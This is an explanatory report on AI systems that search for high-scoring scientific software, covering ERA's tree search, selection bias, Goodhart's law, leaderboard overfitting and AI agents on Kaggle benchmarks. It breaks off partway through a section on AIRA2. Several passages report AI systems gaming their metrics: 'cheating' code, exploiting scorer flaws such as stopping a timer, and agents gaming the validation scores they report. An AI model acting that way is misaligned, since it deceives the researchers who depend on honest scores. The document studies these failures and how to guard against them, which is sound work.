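# When AI Systems Optimise Scientific Scores: Proxy Metrics, Overfitting and the Reliability of Discovered Models

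## How AI systems search for high-scoring scientific software

Many branches of science depend on software that researchers score numerically. They compare weather models by the size of their forecast errors, and programs that label satellite images by how closely the labels match a correct map. In the 2020s several groups began to automate the writing of such software. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that can also write computer code, proposes a solution. A computer runs the code and calculates its score, the LLM receives the result and writes a new version, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. At the end the system returns the version with the highest score. That version may be scientifically better than anything people had written by hand, but it may also have scored highest because of luck, a poorly chosen measure or a mistake in the grading.

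Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is a well-documented AI system that searches for high-scoring scientific software. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2025) announced it in September 2025 alongside a preprint, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on 19 May 2026 (Dorfman and Brenner, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, 2026). The paper, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), covers six problems: merging single-cell gene data from different laboratories, forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions, forecasting time series in general, labelling satellite images, predicting the activity of a zebrafish brain, and evaluating difficult integrals. Its main results are 40 single-cell methods that beat every published method on a public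 leaderboard, and 14 admission models that beat the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The same team defines *empirical software* as software written to maximise a measurable quality score, such as forecasting accuracy. The September 2025 preprint defines a *scorable task* as one that empirical software can solve, which in practice means a problem where a computer can grade a program's output with a number. The team hypothesises that such tasks are everywhere in science. They base this on their own experience and offer no survey, but their examples give it some support. Density functional theory, molecular dynamics and protein structure prediction all count as empirical software under the definition, and each figured in a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature released with the paper, one referee objects that five of the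 six problems are exercises in predictive modelling, so success on them demonstrates good engineering and not scientific discovery. The published text now draws that distinction explicitly.

### The search loop

Genetic programming, which predates LLMs, produces variants of a program by randomly mutating and swapping code fragments, and a "fitness function" determines which variants are kept. In LLM-based systems, the LLM makes informed rewrites instead of random mutations. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also work this way. The ERA team told the referees that ERA and AlphaEvolve had performed about equally well in internal comparisons.

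One round of ERA has four steps.

1. The system assembles a prompt. It contains a description of the problem, the rule for calculating the score, some information about the data, and the code and results of an earlier attempt. The user can add a research idea, for instance a summary of a published method or an instruction to combine two methods.
2. The LLM (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the paper's main experiments) answers with a complete Python program.
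3. ERA runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and calculates its score. This took 1.2 minutes on average for a COVID-19 model and more than three hours for a model of the zebrafish brain.
4. ERA adds the new program to a tree, as a child of the program that the LLM had rewritten, and picks the program to rewrite next.

The last step determines where the search spends its effort. A system that always rewrote the current best program could get stuck on a line of work with no improvements left in it, while one that picked at random would waste most of its attempts on poor code. ERA compromises with a rule called PUCT (Predictor + Upper Confidence bound applied to Trees), adapted from Google DeepMind's programs for the board game Go. For every program *u* in the tree, it computes

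RankScore(*u*) + *c* × *P*(*u*) × √*N* / (1 + *V*(*u*))

and it rewrites the program for which this sum is largest.

RankScore(*u*) is based on the program's place when ERA sorts all programs from worst to best, so ERA rewrites high scorers more often. The rest of the formula is a bonus for neglected programs. *V*(*u*) is the visit count, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each descendant. *N* is the sum of all visit counts. *P*(*u*) is a prior weight, which in other uses of PUCT can favour promising moves in advance. ERA gives every program the same weight, 1 divided by the number of programs in the tree. The constant *c* controls the size of the bonus, and the team settled on *c* = 1. Suppose the tree holds 100 programs whose visit counts sum to 900. A new program, with a visit count of 1, gets a bonus of 0.01 × 30 / 2 = 0.15. A program with 14 descendants has a visit count of 15 and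 gets a bonus of only about 0.02. As a strong program gains descendants, its advantage shrinks and ERA turns to other programs.

ERA compares all candidate programs at once, rather than working down the tree from its root as game-playing programs do, so it can return at any time to a version it wrote hundreds of steps earlier. Ranking the candidates lets the team use one value of *c* for tasks with very different scoring scales, but it discards the size of each lead. This matters for reliability because a program that is ahead by less than the measurement error gains as many places as one that is ahead by a wide margin.

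Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs. The team set the search limit at 300 programs for each separate time-series dataset, 500 for each single-cell run and 2,000 for each COVID-19 run. When the search reaches its limit, ERA returns the highest-scoring program.

Aygün and colleagues compared tree search with repeated independent attempts, using five LLMs on two tasks. Trees of 128 programs beat the best of 1,000 independent attempts in nine of the ten comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error on a flu-forecasting task was 106.55 for independent attempts and 93.07 for tree search. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the differences on both tasks were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The same is true of the one comparison that tree search lost. Each score is the best of three runs and was measured on validation data, which is used to choose between programs. The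 comparisons therefore do not show how much of tree search's advantage would carry over to data that played no part in any choice.

Some of the researchers also spent about six months improving the system's scores on 16 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. They chose the main features of the search algorithm that way, including *c* = 1. ERA's results on those competitions therefore partly reflect this tuning, and the six scientific problems are a fairer test of the design.

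### Training, validation and test sets

To avoid being misled by a score, researchers normally divide the data into three parts. A program fits its internal parameters to the *training set*. Researchers, or a search algorithm, compare finished programs on the *validation set* and choose the best. They then score the chosen program once on the *test set*, which played no part in any earlier decision. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the score that guided the search and the score on data the search never used.

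In the zebrafish task, for example, ERA used the benchmark's own split of the recordings, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The search used only the validation score. The same label can mean different things in different projects. In the single-cell work, the "train" set guided the search, the "validation" set was used to select among repeated searches, and a separate public benchmark served as the test.

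The integrals make a compact example of the whole procedure. The team collected 38 integrals over infinite ranges from a standard reference table, all of them cases where quad(), a widely used Python routine, returns a wrong answer. They split the collection at random into 19 for the search and 19 for the final test. Each candidate program received the score

−log(1 + |(response − answer) / answer|)

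which is zero for a perfect result and falls as the relative error grows. The logarithm keeps a single huge error from dominating. After a search over 1,000 programs, the winner cut each infinite range into finite pieces, integrated the pieces with quad(), and used a classical technique, Euler's transformation, to extrapolate the sum. It came within 3% of the right answer on 17 of the 19 test integrals. A program that had merely stored the 19 answers from the search set would have earned a perfect score there and failed the test, so this is real evidence of a working method. It is evidence about a narrow family of problems, though. All 38 integrals oscillate, many of them resemble one another closely, and one formula appears in both halves with only its parameters left to chance.

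*Leakage* occurs when information from the evaluation data, or from the future, reaches a model before evaluation. It undermines a data split without any visible sign. A forecasting model has leakage if its inputs include figures that health authorities revised after the forecast date. A medical model has leakage if scans of the same patient appear in both the training and evaluation data. The test set then overstates performance, just as the validation set does.

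### Selection bias

Even with no leakage and a scorer that works as intended, the winning program's score in a large search overstates its true performance. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs for a yes-or-no classification task, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 items. On average a program gets 800 items right, but individual results vary by chance. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points.

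Most of the programs score between 77.5% and 82.5%. The search reports only the highest score, and the largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.2 standard errors above the mean. The best program therefore appears to be about 84% accurate, about 4 points above its true accuracy. On 1,000 new items, the same program will most likely score around 80%. *Selection bias* is the overstatement that results from reporting the best of many noisy scores as if it were the only one.

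The effect depends much more on the number of items than on the number of programs. With 10 programs instead of 1,000, the winner would gain about 2 points from luck, and with 10,000 programs about 5. With 10,000 items instead of 1,000, the best of 1,000 programs would gain 1.3 points from luck. The calculation also assumes that the programs make their mistakes independently. Programs from one search tree share much of their code, so they tend to fail on the same items. This lowers the effective number of independent programs and so reduces the bias.

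In a real search the programs also differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true accuracy and chance error both follow roughly normal distributions, the genuine share of the lead is

(variance of true accuracy) / (variance of true accuracy + variance of the error).

In the example, the error variance is 1.6 (the square of 1.265 points). If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points, about 85% of the winner's lead over the average would be real, compared with about 14% if the standard deviation were half a point. The top score is therefore a fairly reliable guide early in a search, when candidates differ widely in quality, but a new record is mostly luck once scores have levelled off and the remaining candidates are near-copies of each other.

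The programs in the example did not depend on each other's scores, but in ERA they do, because the LLM is shown how earlier code performed and the system returns to the versions that did best. If a version scored well because it happened to suit some quirk of the validation items, later versions derived from it inherit that fit and build on it. This is *adaptive overfitting*, fitting the peculiarities of a reused evaluation set because earlier scores on it guided later attempts. In principle it can inflate a score by far more than the 4 points in the example, although theorists have derived bounds on how quickly a reused set becomes unreliable.

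### Goodhart's law

Even a precisely measured score can be the wrong thing to optimise, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. This is separate from selection bias, which concerns errors in measuring the score. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin, which Marilyn Strathern popularised a year later.

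A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal scientists care about. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can stop it from tracking the goal.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for noise. The program that scores 84% with a true accuracy of 80% is an example.
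- **Extremal.** Optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An anemometer that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit will mislead anyone who uses it to rank the most violent storms.
- **Causal.** The optimiser's own intervention changes the relationship. An engineer who puts many windmills on the windiest site slows the wind there, and the original measurements stop predicting the yield.
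- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with different aims, games the metric. When a funder rewards citations, some researchers will trade citations with their colleagues.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. A statistician can correct for regressional error by discounting high scores, as in the variance calculation above. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range don't show what happens outside it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant from chatbot training. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A model that learns to predict human ratings may then use length as a clue, and selecting answers with high predicted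 ratings produces longer answers that are no better.

That paper set the adversarial variant aside on the grounds that the models it studied were not capable enough to manipulate their metric. The ERA team no longer took that view of their own system, and when a referee raised the possibility of manipulation, they replied that AI systems can "cheat" and produce code that doesn't merit its high score.

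*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the four-way scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is persuasive here because, with ordinary noise, the highest-scoring program is still the most likely to be the best, and a researcher who picks it has only overestimated how good it is. In the other variants, the researcher may pick the wrong program.

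Majka and El-Mhamdi write the score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between score and goal, and study the candidates whose *M* exceeds a rising threshold. If *G* and *ξ* are both normally distributed and *G* varies more than *ξ*, then *G* keeps rising with *M*. If they are also independent, the expected value of *G* rises, for each unit increase in *M*, by the variance of *G* divided by the variance of *M*. But as the threshold rises, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the candidates above it falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In a program search, it would mean that the top group as a whole is better than the rest, but the order within that group carries almost no information about which programs are better.

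If the discrepancy is instead heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than in a normal distribution, a very high score is more likely to come from an extreme discrepancy than from an exceptionally good program. In the weak form, the average value of *G* stays below *G*'s maximum however high *M* climbs. In the strong form, the average falls to *G*'s minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where this happens because large discrepancies occur together with small values of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had similarly found that normal errors produce only a very weak effect, whereas errors with a thicker power-law tail than the goal make *M* and *G* negatively correlated among the top scores.

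Majka and El-Mhamdi say that researchers still need to measure how common heavy tails are, so which case applies to scientific software is still an open question. Both probably occur. The chance error in an average over 1,000 items is close to normal. A scorer bug that gives full marks to an empty answer causes a rare but very large error, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, and a search over thousands of programs may well find it.

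### Which failures fresh data can reveal

The variants of Goodhart's law classify problems by cause, but for a researcher whose program scores suspiciously well, it is more practical to classify them by the check that would expose them. The simplest check is to grade the program with the same scorer on new data from the same source.

Testing a program on fresh data that the search did not use reveals both selection bias and adaptive overfitting, because either one makes the score drop back towards its true level. The size of the drop can help distinguish them. In the example of 1,000 programs, luck in selection accounts for about 4 points, so a drop of 10 points would suggest that the search had also overfitted to the validation set.

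*Proxy failure* is a real and repeatable rise in the metric without a matching gain in the goal, so testing on more data of the same kind does not reveal it. A model of a neural circuit can predict activity accurately in one new recording after another and still have the wrong wiring, if its predictions rest on a statistical shortcut. Finding the problem requires measuring the goal in another way, such as with an experiment that intervenes on the circuit or a second metric with different weaknesses. Aygün and colleagues leave this work to the user. They describe designing a metric as itself an iterative process, and in their reply to the referees they add that scientists revise a scoring function when a solution maximises it but misses the true objective.

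Whether fresh data exposes *score exploitation*, which means raising the score through a flaw in the scoring procedure instead of by doing the task, depends on where the flaw lies. A program that stored the answers to the 19 search integrals would fail on new ones, so fresh data would expose it. But a program that competes on speed and stops the scorer's clock would post the same impossible time on any input. The ERA team described two safeguards to the referees. People read the winning code, and the test scores are kept well away from the part of the system that writes programs. Isolating the test scores guards against adaptive overfitting but does little against a flaw that the validation and test scorers share, so protection against such a flaw depends on the people reading the code. It can also be hard to separate skill from exploitation. One of ERA's prompts for Kaggle, a set of general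 tips for winning, included the instruction to "Investigate the data for potential leaks" but did not specify whether the LLM should remove them or use them to raise its leaderboard score.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions under which a model was scored and those in which it is used. Fresh data from the scoring conditions cannot reveal it. A hospital forecast tuned on one winter may do well on other weeks of that winter but badly in the next, when a new variant circulates or hospitals report admissions differently. Detecting the shift requires data from the place or period of use. For forecasts, the strictest test is *prospective evaluation*, which scores predictions submitted before the outcomes existed and so also rules out leakage from the future. According to Google Research (2026), Google began testing ERA's models this way in November 2025 by submitting weekly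 forecasts to the CDC's flu challenge.

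## Kaggle and ImageNet: how much people overfitted shared test sets

Two large studies from 2019 found that reusing shared test sets had caused little overfitting in machine learning. Statistics textbooks tell researchers to use a test set once, and in theory reuse can make the scores worthless. Yet for years thousands of machine-learning researchers scored models on the same few collections of images, read each other's results and tried again. Competitors on Kaggle did the same with shared leaderboards.

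### How wrong the scores could have been

Suppose a researcher fixes *k* models before seeing any scores, then grades them all on *n* test items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result: the probability that at least one score misses the true value by more than *ε* is at most 2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*). Setting this equal to a small failure probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the largest error to expect:

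*ε* = √(ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*n*))

With 1,000 models, 10,000 items and *δ* = 0.05, the error is at most 2.3 percentage points. This limit grows slowly as models are added because *k* is inside a logarithm, so a million models would raise it only to 3.0 points.

The calculation fails once earlier scores influence the choice of later models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) puts the possible error then at roughly √(*k*/*n*). With the same 1,000 models and 10,000 items, the error could be about 0.32, which would make most accuracy scores meaningless.

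A contestant with no skill can produce an error of this kind. If the answers to a yes-or-no task are coin flips, nobody can truly beat 50%. Suppose a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Their scores vary by about half a point, and the best is about 51.6%. The contestant then reverses every answer in the submissions that scored below 50%, so the 1,000 sets now beat chance on these items by an average of 0.4 points. A majority vote among them combines these advantages and scores about 60%, but it would get 50% on new items. The inflation is about a third of √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items.

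For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, researchers mostly compare models on a set of 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculated that 257,397 models chosen in advance could be tested on that set with a 95% probability that every score would be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Under the √(*k*/*n*) rule, the error could reach one percentage point after five models.

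### Ways to limit what a score reveals

*Adaptive data analysis* is the study of how to draw valid conclusions when earlier results on the same data guide later questions. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues founded the field with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). In their approach, the analyst sees the data only through an algorithm that answers questions about the data as a whole but reveals very little about any single item, for instance by adding a little random noise to each answer. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which protects personal records by limiting how much any one record can affect the output. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual items cannot fit a model to their quirks. With such noise, the amount of data needed grows with the square root of the number of questions, so 100 times as many questions require about 10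 times as much data instead of 100 times.

The same group applied the idea to test sets in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, lets the analyst work freely on the training data but controls all access to the held-out data. If a model's results on the two sets roughly agree, Thresholdout returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out items. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with noise added. In an experiment on synthetic data, ordinary reuse of the held-out set misled the analyst, and Thresholdout prevented this.

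Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where the organiser needs an accurate score only for the best model so far. The organiser picks a step size *η*, say 0.01. If a submission's error rate is more than *η* below the lowest reported so far, the Ladder reports the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise it repeats the old one. For example, if the lowest reported error is 0.20, submissions with errors of 0.195 and 0.40 both get the answer 0.20. A contestant who submits random guesses can then rarely tell which of them did slightly better than chance, so the majority-vote trick stops working.

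The proof counts the possible sequences of answers. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the Ladder can report only about 1/*η* improvements, however many models are submitted. Everything the contestant learned from the test set can be reconstructed from a list of when these improvements happened and the new scores. Few such lists are possible, so the contestant could have produced only a limited number of models, and the bound for models fixed in advance applies to all of them together. With 1,000 submissions, 10,000 test items and the best choice of *η*, Blum and Hardt's inequality guarantees an error of no more than about 0.16 with 95% probability. This bound is too loose to be much use for judging a model, but it hardly grows with the number of submissions. A million submissions would raise it only to about 0.19.

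In practice the Ladder did better than its guarantee. Under Blum and Hardt's attack, the error of a Kaggle-style leaderboard grew quickly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's stayed small. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, the two leaderboards gave nearly identical results because the contestants had barely overfitted.

The Ladder still has weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a "step-forward" attack that exploits each new best score the Ladder releases, even though the score is rounded. The paper proposes releasing an estimate from randomly resampled test data instead. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed to keep the error low grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant controls.

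### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle's rules provide a natural experiment. The organiser normally splits the test items at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the items without knowing which part each belongs to, and they see only their public scores until the deadline. The private scores then decide the winners. Because the split is random and contestants can adapt only to the public scores, the gap between public and private scores estimates adaptive overfitting.

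*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Accuracy was the score in 34 of them, and in all but one of these, the submissions' private accuracy was close to their public accuracy. The exception was a competition on recognising the surface under a robot, whose organisers confirmed that the public and private parts of the test set differed systematically.

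The competition on recognising spoken commands is a severe test because contestants made 24,263 submissions against a public set of only 3,171 items. For a set of that size, the formula for models fixed in advance allows an error of 4.7 points, and √(*k*/*n*) exceeds 1, so the worst-case theory guarantees nothing. Among the top 10% of submissions, private accuracy was about one point higher than public accuracy. In an insurance competition with 24,532 submissions, the top public scores were about a point too high.

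Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce a public-private gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the competitions they examined in detail. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as one would expect if people had adapted to the public scores. With test sets this large, though, a gap of a fraction of a point can be statistically significant. The calculation also treats submissions as independent, even though many contestants used the same software libraries.

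Averaged over all submissions, the difference between public and private accuracy was usually within two points and as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger differences. One was the robot competition, and three others had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting. The seven-person case suggests that the number of independent subjects matters as well as the number of items.

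Contestants' rankings were less stable than their scores. When hundreds of teams are nearly tied, small chance differences can move a team many places, even without overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, also finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together but can vary considerably.

The Higgs boson challenge shows that a team could overfit a public leaderboard. Nearly 2,000 participants tried to separate signs of the Higgs particle from background events in simulated data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private one. The team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its public results showed a sharp peak that was missing from the private data. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on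 Kaggle competitions, grades agents on the private leaderboard because submissions sometimes overfitted the public one.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Academic benchmarks usually have no private leaderboard. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether a decade of reuse had made two of the most popular benchmarks unreliable: ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs, trucks and ships. They built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedures.

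They took new pictures from the original sources, which were a larger archive of tiny images for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet. From Flickr, they used only photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They matched the search keywords and reused the labelling instructions. Two graduate students on the team labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures, and paid online workers labelled the ImageNet ones. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point.

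Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. For the best ImageNet model, the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as a selection of the results shows.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
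| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A drop in accuracy could come from chance, from adaptive overfitting to the old images, or from a systematic difference between old and new images. The new test sets are too large for chance to explain drops of this size. Adaptive overfitting should have affected later models most, since their designers had seen more results from the old test set, and gains on the old images would then have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new ones. Recht and colleagues instead found that accuracy on the new images rose in a straight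 line with accuracy on the old ones, with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old images would improve from about 79% to 88% on the new ones.

The remaining explanation for the drop in accuracy is a difference between the images, and Recht and colleagues showed that a small difference is enough. For every ImageNet candidate picture, they knew what fraction of the workers had selected it as showing the object in question. They built three test sets from the same pool of pictures and removed wrongly labelled images from each. In the set that best matched the original ImageNet, workers had selected the average picture 73% of the time, and model accuracy was 11.8 points below the original level. In a set with an average of 85%, it was 3.2 points below. In the set of pictures that workers had selected most often, with an average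 of 93%, it was 2.1 points *above*. The choice among correctly labelled pictures therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the range across all the neural networks developed after AlexNet.

Harder images can lower every classifier's score without changing the ranking. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the classifier's skill minus the image's difficulty. They offer it only as a possible mechanism, but it fits their CIFAR-10 figures well. Converting the accuracies to positions on a standard bell curve shows that the weakest and strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table both fall by about 0.45 standard deviations. This would explain the slope of 1.69 without any special robustness in the better classifiers, because the same fall in standard deviations removes fewer percentage points when accuracy is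 closer to 100%. On ImageNet the fall grows slightly, from 0.31 standard deviations for AlexNet to 0.36 for PNASNet. Either slight overfitting or a wider spread of difficulty in the new images would produce that pattern.

Recht and colleagues also point out that overfitting would not show up in their comparison if it affected every model's score by the same number of points. The Kaggle study partly addresses this problem, since most of its public and private sets came from random splits of the same data.

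### Why people overfitted so little

One explanation is that the models were alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong about the same picture 85% of the time. The figure would have been 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. Shared mistakes reduce selection bias, as they do among programs from one search tree. Accounting for this similarity roughly quadrupled the number of models that could safely share the test set. But a factor of four is small compared with the gap between 257,397 models and five, and the calculation applies to models fixed in advance, so similarity can only be part of the explanation.

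Limited feedback may also be part of the explanation. Researchers tend to build on methods that clearly beat the previous record and forget the rest. Blum and Hardt noted that this resembles the Ladder, because the research community unintentionally ignores small fluctuations. Kaggle also limits how often contestants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores.

Most image researchers also trained similar networks with similar algorithms on the same training data, so they never tried the unusual models that would best exploit a test set. Other theorists have shown that overfitting is harder when analysts make little use of results from long ago, or when a task has many categories. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, an idea they tested on AI agents.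 Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations apply at once. Recht and colleagues said in 2019 that their data could not show which mattered most.

### What a benchmark can establish

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the Kaggle study and the similarity study, has since written a book on benchmarks. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers broke statistical rules in using them, yet the benchmarks worked. Hardt argues that benchmarks are reliable for ranking models, because the ranking tends to stay the same from one dataset to the next, while accuracy changes even between similar datasets. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise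 differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt doubts that this stability extends to large language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what text such a model was trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training data included more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Many current benchmarks also combine scores from a wide range of tasks, so adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the top models. Reliable answers also become harder to obtain as models become more capable than the people who grade them. According to the summary in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt's position in October 2026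 was that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

A reliable ranking is less useful in science than in a competition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* suggests asking of any benchmark whether the ordering of models, the level of their scores, or the link between the score and the ability it stands for holds up. A hospital that plans its beds around a forecast depends on the level of the error, and a biologist studying how a circuit works depends on the link. The ImageNet evidence mainly supports the ordering, and only coarsely. PNASNet and NASNet swapped places on the new images even though their scores on those images were exactly the same.

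### When an AI system submits thousands of programs

Models found by AI search are probably similar to one another too. Mania and colleagues found that the models in two automated searches on CIFAR-10 were highly similar. A search can still overfit if it combines many variants chosen because each scored slightly above average, which is how the contestant with random guesses reached 60%. Human competitors also combine models often, but a program can combine far more of them.

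Limited feedback protects against overfitting much less in ERA than in Kaggle competitions. Many separate teams made the 24,263 submissions in the speech competition, and each learned mostly from its own scores. A single ERA run on COVID-19 forecasts can score 2,000 programs and use every result to decide what to rewrite next. The Ladder reports only clear improvements, but in ERA even a tiny lead moves a program up the ranking. An operator could restore some protection by adding the Ladder's rule, though parallel agents that pool their results would weaken it again, much as a contestant can by using extra accounts.

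Scientific data can also be scarcer than Kaggle data. ERA's search for an integration method used 19 integrals, far fewer than 10,000 items. Larger datasets may hold thousands of measurements from one animal or one winter, which resembles the competition with seven human subjects. Roelofs and colleagues studied only classification, where one item can change the average score very little, and left open whether people overfit more when they predict quantities. Most of ERA's scientific tasks involve predicting quantities, and in a forecast a few extreme weeks can dominate the total error.

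Kaggle contestants also had a reason to avoid overfitting the public leaderboard, because they knew the prize depended on private scores. A program search selects programs by validation score alone, so nothing discourages overfitting to that score unless the operator adds a safeguard. The closest human parallel is the Higgs team that tuned its parameters semi-automatically and dropped from first place to eighth.

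## AI agents in machine-learning competitions: the gap between validation and test scores

AI agents that enter Kaggle competitions often write a better program than the one they submit. An agent here is an LLM that can run code, read the results and decide what to try next. It chooses its submission by validation score, but the program with the best validation score may not have the best test score. Studies from 2025 and 2026 estimate that choosing the wrong program lowers the rate of medals won by between almost nothing and more than 15 percentage points, and their findings differ on whether overfitting is the cause.

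Most of this research uses MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent receives a task description and labelled training data, typically works for 24 hours on one or more graphics processors (GPUs), and submits predictions for a test set whose answers it should never see. Researchers compare its test score with the human competitors' scores. The *medal rate* is the share of runs that would have earned at least a bronze medal. The *percentile rank* is the share of the human leaderboard that the agent beat.

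The agent gets no test scores while it works, so it sets aside part of the labelled data to compute its own validation scores. It uses these to guide its search and, at the end, to choose which version to submit. An error in a score can therefore lead the agent to waste hours on a poor idea or submit a weaker version.

### What a perfect choice would gain

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents lose by choosing their final program by validation score. When they instead picked the program with the best test score from each run, as an "oracle" with access to the answers could, the medal rate was 9 to 13 percentage points higher. They also found that agents' results peaked early and then got worse as the search went on, which they attributed to overfitting.

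An oracle comparison overstates what better validation could recover, because choosing the program with the best test score introduces selection bias. If 20 programs all had a true accuracy of 80%, luck on a 1,000-item test set would raise the oracle's score by up to about 2.4 points. On a crowded leaderboard, even a fraction of a point can decide a medal.

### AIRA2: hiding the validation data

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) followed up the 2025 result. Many of the same researchers built a new agent and tested why validation scores mislead. They list several sources of the gap. Agents can game the scores they report. Agents also often use the same validation data both to guide the search and to choose the winner. Many draw a new random validation split for each program, so a mediocre program can win by getting an easy one. The scoring code may also contain bugs, or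 the surrounding software may misread the score in a program's printed output.

A single false score can spoil an agent's search for a better model. In one competition, entrants predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, or whether they will call it a tie. An agent stored the true outcomes as words but specified the labels as the numbers 0, 1 and 2 when it called the scoring function, which came from the standard library scikit-learn. The function found no matches and returned an error of exactly 0.0 for any predictions. Because zero error is a perfect score, a search that relies on it will rank this program first until time runs out, even though the underlying model was unremarkable. Rare but enormous scoring errors like this one produce the stronger forms of Goodhart's law.

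AIRA2 uses a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation to prevent such failures. Before the search starts, the researchers divide the labelled data once, at random, into three parts:

- The agents train their models on 80% of the data, with labels.
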